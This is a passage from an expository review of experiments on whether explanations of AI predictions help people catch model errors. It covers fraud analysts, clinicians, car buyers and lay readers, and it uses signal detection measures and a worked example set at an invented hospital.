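The emergency-department team described above found real problems using grouped explanations, but it had no comparison group. To measure what explanations add, researchers need to give some people only the model's labels and others the labels with explanations, then count the errors each group catches. They also need to count the correct labels each group overrules, since a doctor who rejected every label would catch all the errors.

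### What doctors gain and lose by overruling labels

Suppose doctors at the invented hospital review the 230 patients $f$ labelled positive. If they correct 40 of the 80 false positives but overturn 30 of the 150 true positives, accuracy rises from 87% to 88%. If they overturn the same 30 but correct only 20 false positives, accuracy falls to 86%. In the last column, a missed illness again counts as nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

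| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ alone | 150 | 80 | 50 | 720 | 87% | 530 |
| Doctors correct 40 false positives | 120 | 40 | 80 | 760 | 88% | 760 |
| Doctors correct 20 false positives | 120 | 60 | 80 | 740 | 86% | 780 |
| No review, raised threshold | 120 | 30 | 80 | 770 | 89% | 750 |

Both reviews do more harm than good by this count, because 30 more ill patients go untreated. Even the gain in accuracy is unimpressive, since raising the threshold would have lost the same number of true positives and removed 50 false positives without using any of the doctors' time.

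The doctors who correct 40 false positives have some skill, since they overrule half of the wrong positive labels but only a fifth of the correct ones. The doctors who correct 20 overrule a quarter of the wrong labels and a fifth of the correct ones. They are hardly better than chance, because 20 of the 50 positive labels they overrule are wrong, and 50 picked at random would include about 17 wrong ones.

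*Discrimination* is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Response bias* is a general tendency to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the two with signal detection theory, which measures discrimination as

$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong labels overruled}) - z(\text{share of correct labels overruled})$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −0.84. The first group of doctors has a $d'$ of 0.84 and the second 0.17. Someone who can't tell wrong labels from correct ones has a $d'$ of 0.

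If an explanation only makes doctors trust the model more, they catch fewer of its errors but also overrule fewer of its correct labels. Their accuracy still rises if the model is more accurate than they are. Accuracy can also stay the same while the way people make decisions changes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people reached similar accuracy with two designs of AI support, but the design that recommended an answer led them to accept weaker evidence.

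### Shapley values for fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested surrogate explanations on 37 reviewers, some of them professional fraud analysts. The reviewers made 3,735 decisions on cases from five data sets, one of which contained real financial transactions. They marked each case as a risk or not and rated their confidence. For some cases they saw a bar chart of Shapley values with short written reasons, and for others no explanation.

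The Shapley values came from an additive surrogate like KernelSHAP's, which a second model was trained to produce quickly. The researchers compared eight versions that differ in what replaces a feature when it is "off". None had a detectable effect on accuracy. They changed the odds of a correct decision by factors of 0.76 to 1.19, all of which could be due to chance. But three versions multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6.

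The study can't rule out a useful effect, though. For the version with the best result, the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers made 85% of decisions correctly without explanations, they would make between 82% and 91% correctly with explanations.

Reviewers were much less likely to be right when the model's score was far from the truth, but their confidence fell only a little. They may have copied the model's mistakes, or the same cases may be hard for both people and models. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A confident reviewer is probably less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, though higher confidence doesn't prove that reviewers accepted more wrong scores.

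The team also checked whether standard computer tests of explanations predict reviewers' opinions. Explanations that did better on these tests, including tests of faithfulness to the model, were not clearer to reviewers and did not make reviewers more confident. A good faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that an explanation will be useful to a doctor.

In an earlier experiment with a similar result, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked experts to judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct, with and without SHAP explanations. The explanations made no significant difference to the experts' performance. They did influence how the experts reasoned, but the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

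Alerts are positive predictions, so this experiment tested only whether people can tell false positives from true ones. A false negative produces no alert, so nobody reviews it. At the invented hospital, doctors who reviewed only the positive labels could correct at most 80 of the 130 errors, however good the explanations were.

### Explanations written by language models

Many experiments from 2026 test explanations that a large language model writes in ordinary sentences. These explanations are not surrogates, because nobody fits a simple model to the outputs. Several of the studies are still relevant here because they report separately how people respond to right and wrong advice.

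Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. For each of 16 cars, participants saw photographs, technical details and GPT-5.1's advice. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of them. Half of the participants also saw GPT-5.1's reasons.

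| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, which only just passed the study's test for significance. The gain came from participants following correct advice more often, and most of the advice was correct. They did not catch more of the wrong advice. By the formula above, $d'$ rose from 0.27 to 0.35. Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong advice, so this small improvement in discrimination could be due to chance.

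They also showed some participants what GPT-5.1 had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. This raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the same changes would have lowered it if the advice had been right only half the time. People seem to have been reassured when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement carried no information.

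The group that saw both the separate assessments and the explanations decided correctly most often, 66.9% of the time. Someone who always followed the advice would have been correct 75% of the time.

A 2026 skin-disease experiment by Xuhai Xu and colleagues found a larger effect. Digital Health Insights reports that a language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and reduced it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. If these figures are percentage points, the explanations would raise overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. With an AI that is right 87% of the time, like the one at the invented hospital, people's accuracy would rise by about nine points, even though they would be much worse at catching its errors.

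Clinicians in the same study reacted differently from lay people. Wrong AI assistance did not mislead them, and they did best when they saw only the prediction, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. But lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, whereas clinicians listed possible diagnoses, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from their tasks rather than their expertise.

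Medical students seem closer to the lay people. Teng, Tan and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 111 of them (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, 2026). Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. After a misleading explanation, the students' confidence also did not indicate whether they were right.

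*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of participants who were more accurate than the AI they worked with. This share was similar for people who saw only the prediction and people who saw a neutral explanation, but lower for people who saw an explanation written to persuade.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people got worse at detecting wrong answers as explanations became more convincing. The explanations they rated most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer had been generated independently of that process. A strong explanation is therefore not a reason to accept an answer. However, most of the answers whose explanations people found unhelpful were wrong, so a weak explanation might be a reason to check the answer.

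### Clinicians with biased or mistaken models

Explanations should help when a model is systematically biased, because clinicians who see what the model relies on might notice the bias. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians saw chest X-rays and other details of real patients with respiratory failure, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They also saw an AI's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned some of the clinicians, 226 according to The Hospitalist, to see explanations as well.

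AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that, with biased predictions, the clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them. The explanations may have helped a little, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both figures were well below the clinicians' baseline.

Wrong suggestions can strongly sway even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experiment did not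 test explanations, but it shows how large an effect they would have to counteract.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review, reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The heat maps came from the network's internal gradients, not from a surrogate. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% were wrong. If all the other changes corrected a mistake, every 100 changes would produce a net gain of 38 correct decisions (69 fixed minus 31 spoiled). At that rate, the explanations would have had to change only about 2% of decisions to raise accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

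The most encouraging result for clinicians is in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% when they saw only an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The dermatologists could have reached a higher balanced accuracy by following an accurate AI more often, as the car buyers did, without catching more of its errors. Balanced accuracy also averages the accuracy for people with and without melanoma, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from fewer missed melanomas or fewer false alarms.

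*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) has a better design for studying errors. Participants checked whether software had correctly aligned medical images, using equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Some worked alone, some with an AI and some with an AI and explanations. People often did well when the AI was right but struggled to overrule its false positives and false negatives. When the researchers weighted the results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice, accuracy was 54.7% for people alone and 68.1% for people with the AI and explanations, higher mainly because the AI is usually right.

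AI help can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked brief arousals in sleep recordings. One expert, who used the AI to check finished work, had the fewest false negatives of all but many more false positives. This expert had mostly added events that the AI suggested, which resembles lowering the threshold for marking an event. That could be the right choice if missed events are the more serious mistake, but it does not show that the expert got better at recognising arousals.

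### Predicting what the model will say

Some researchers ask people to predict the model's output instead of the correct answer, because people who understand a model should be able to do so. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, including objects it had missed and objects it had wrongly detected. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for the examples.

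People with heat maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them and 50% for guessing. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant but less than one photograph in 14. The heat maps were made by tracing the network's output back through its layers, so they were not surrogates either. The researchers had tried LIME in a pilot, but most participants preferred the heat maps because they followed the outlines of objects, while LIME coloured whole patches.

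Two studies of actual surrogates reached different conclusions about which method works better. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, gave LIME explanations to 24 people and SHAP explanations to 22. The black box was a neural network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. Participants found SHAP significantly harder to understand for homes near the boundary between two classes, where many errors are likely. Both groups got better at predicting the network's output when they also saw explanations of misclassified and counterfactual homes, and the LIME group then did better than the SHAP group.

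The study had no group without explanations, so the comparison can't show whether either method helps. Jalali and colleagues also replaced the names of the features with codes such as "F1", because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about crime rates instead of reading the charts. That makes sense in a test of whether people can read an explanation, but it also keeps them from using the knowledge they would need to notice that the network's reason is bad.

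Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, found the opposite ranking. Their participants tried to predict whether a detector would label a document as human or machine writing. They then saw explanations for other, similar documents and tried again. SHAP helped them most. LIME made their predictions worse, although participants rated it the most useful of the three methods tested. (The third was Anchor, which gives if-then rules such as "if the document contains this word, the detector will usually say machine".)

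Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that practice may also have improved people's second attempt, but that would not explain why LIME made them worse. Few people know which words give away machine writing, so they had little to check the LIME explanations against. LIME was popular in this experiment even though it made people worse, which suggests that asking users whether an explanation helped is not a reliable way to find out.

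Even people who could predict every one of the model's labels would still have to work out which of them are wrong.

### Explanations that make errors look better

In some experiments, explanations have affected how people judge wrong predictions in particular. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) describes two experiments in which a total of 349 participants judged a network's readings of handwritten digits. As an explanation, some participants also saw similar digits from the training data. The researchers found these with a "twin" of the network, a model that compares cases using the network's feature weights. The twin is similar to a surrogate, although users see its examples rather than its workings.

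In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), people who saw the examples rated the network's mistakes as more correct than people who did not, though they still recognised them as mistakes. The examples had no similar effect on ratings of correct readings, so they narrowed the gap between ratings of right and wrong readings rather than making people more accepting in general. However, people may already have rated correct readings so highly that their ratings had little room to rise.

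Ford and Keane then showed 96 English speakers both familiar digits and digits from Kannada, an Indian script. Participants saw explanations for both, but found it harder to tell the network's correct readings from its mistakes when the digits were Kannada. Someone who doesn't know the script can't easily tell whether three similar-looking symbols are the same digit. A patient or a very junior doctor looking at an explanation of a scan is in a similar position.

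### Recognising an unsound model

People may do better when they judge a whole model instead of single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the training pictures, wolves stood in snow and huskies did not, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Participants looked at ten of its predictions and said whether they trusted it. Their trust fell after they saw LIME explanations of the same predictions.

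This is real evidence for a surrogate, but the test was easy. Snow is visible in a photograph, covers whole patches and obviously isn't part of a wolf. Participants also saw the same pictures twice, which might have made some suspicious even without an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues ran two more experiments with text classifiers. In one, people picked the better of two models, and in the other they removed words that a model should not use. People succeeded at both, but Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that neither experiment had a group without explanations, so we don't know how well people would have done without them.

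Professionals can sometimes find less obvious faults. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, asked 18 machine-learning practitioners to look for faults in a model that identifies birds. One such fault might be recognising a woodpecker by the cactus it sits on. The practitioners could combine heat maps, written summaries and "what if" questions, and two-thirds of them identified faults. Others misread the explanations and reported the wrong faults, because they favoured evidence for what they already believed. This study had no comparison group either.

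Lay people who aren't looking for faults may not notice that a model is inaccurate. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), some lay participants worked with an accurate model and others with an inaccurate one. With the inaccurate model, participants' accuracy was very low whether they saw which concepts the model had detected or saw no explanation. Those who could correct the concepts were more accurate, but the researchers say they can't conclude that the corrections were the cause. These explanations came from a model built around concepts, not from a surrogate.

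### Explanations that people can check

A few results suggest that explanations work better when they point to something the reader can verify. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked facts with the help of an AI. The AI's explanations quoted the relevant evidence and described how it supported the AI's verdict or degree of certainty. People who saw these explanations did not accept wrong advice more often than people who saw no explanation. Earlier fact-checking studies had found that explanations without such quotations could mislead people.

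This is better than the skin-disease result for lay people, but it does not show that participants caught more errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives statistics for what appears to be the same experiment and reports no significant difference in over-reliance between the groups. One participant said that the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic, so they may help some people in some cases.

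*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) reports a more positive result from a study of radiology reports. When lay readers and the AI had both given a wrong answer, the readers moved towards the right one after seeing the AI's explanation. The researchers think the explanation led readers to reflect on their own judgment. Extra reflection can also lead readers away from right answers, so it would be useful to know how often the same explanations did that.

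*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one on detecting deceptive text and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. It estimates that people who made the best use of the explanations and the text could have been about 10% more accurate in the first experiment, and 15% in the second, than with the AI's prediction alone. Most of that possible gain came from information in the text itself, which a good explanation could have helped people use.

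A surrogate could help a doctor in the same way, but only if she checks the highlighted features against the patient's record. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions, even when the words were random.
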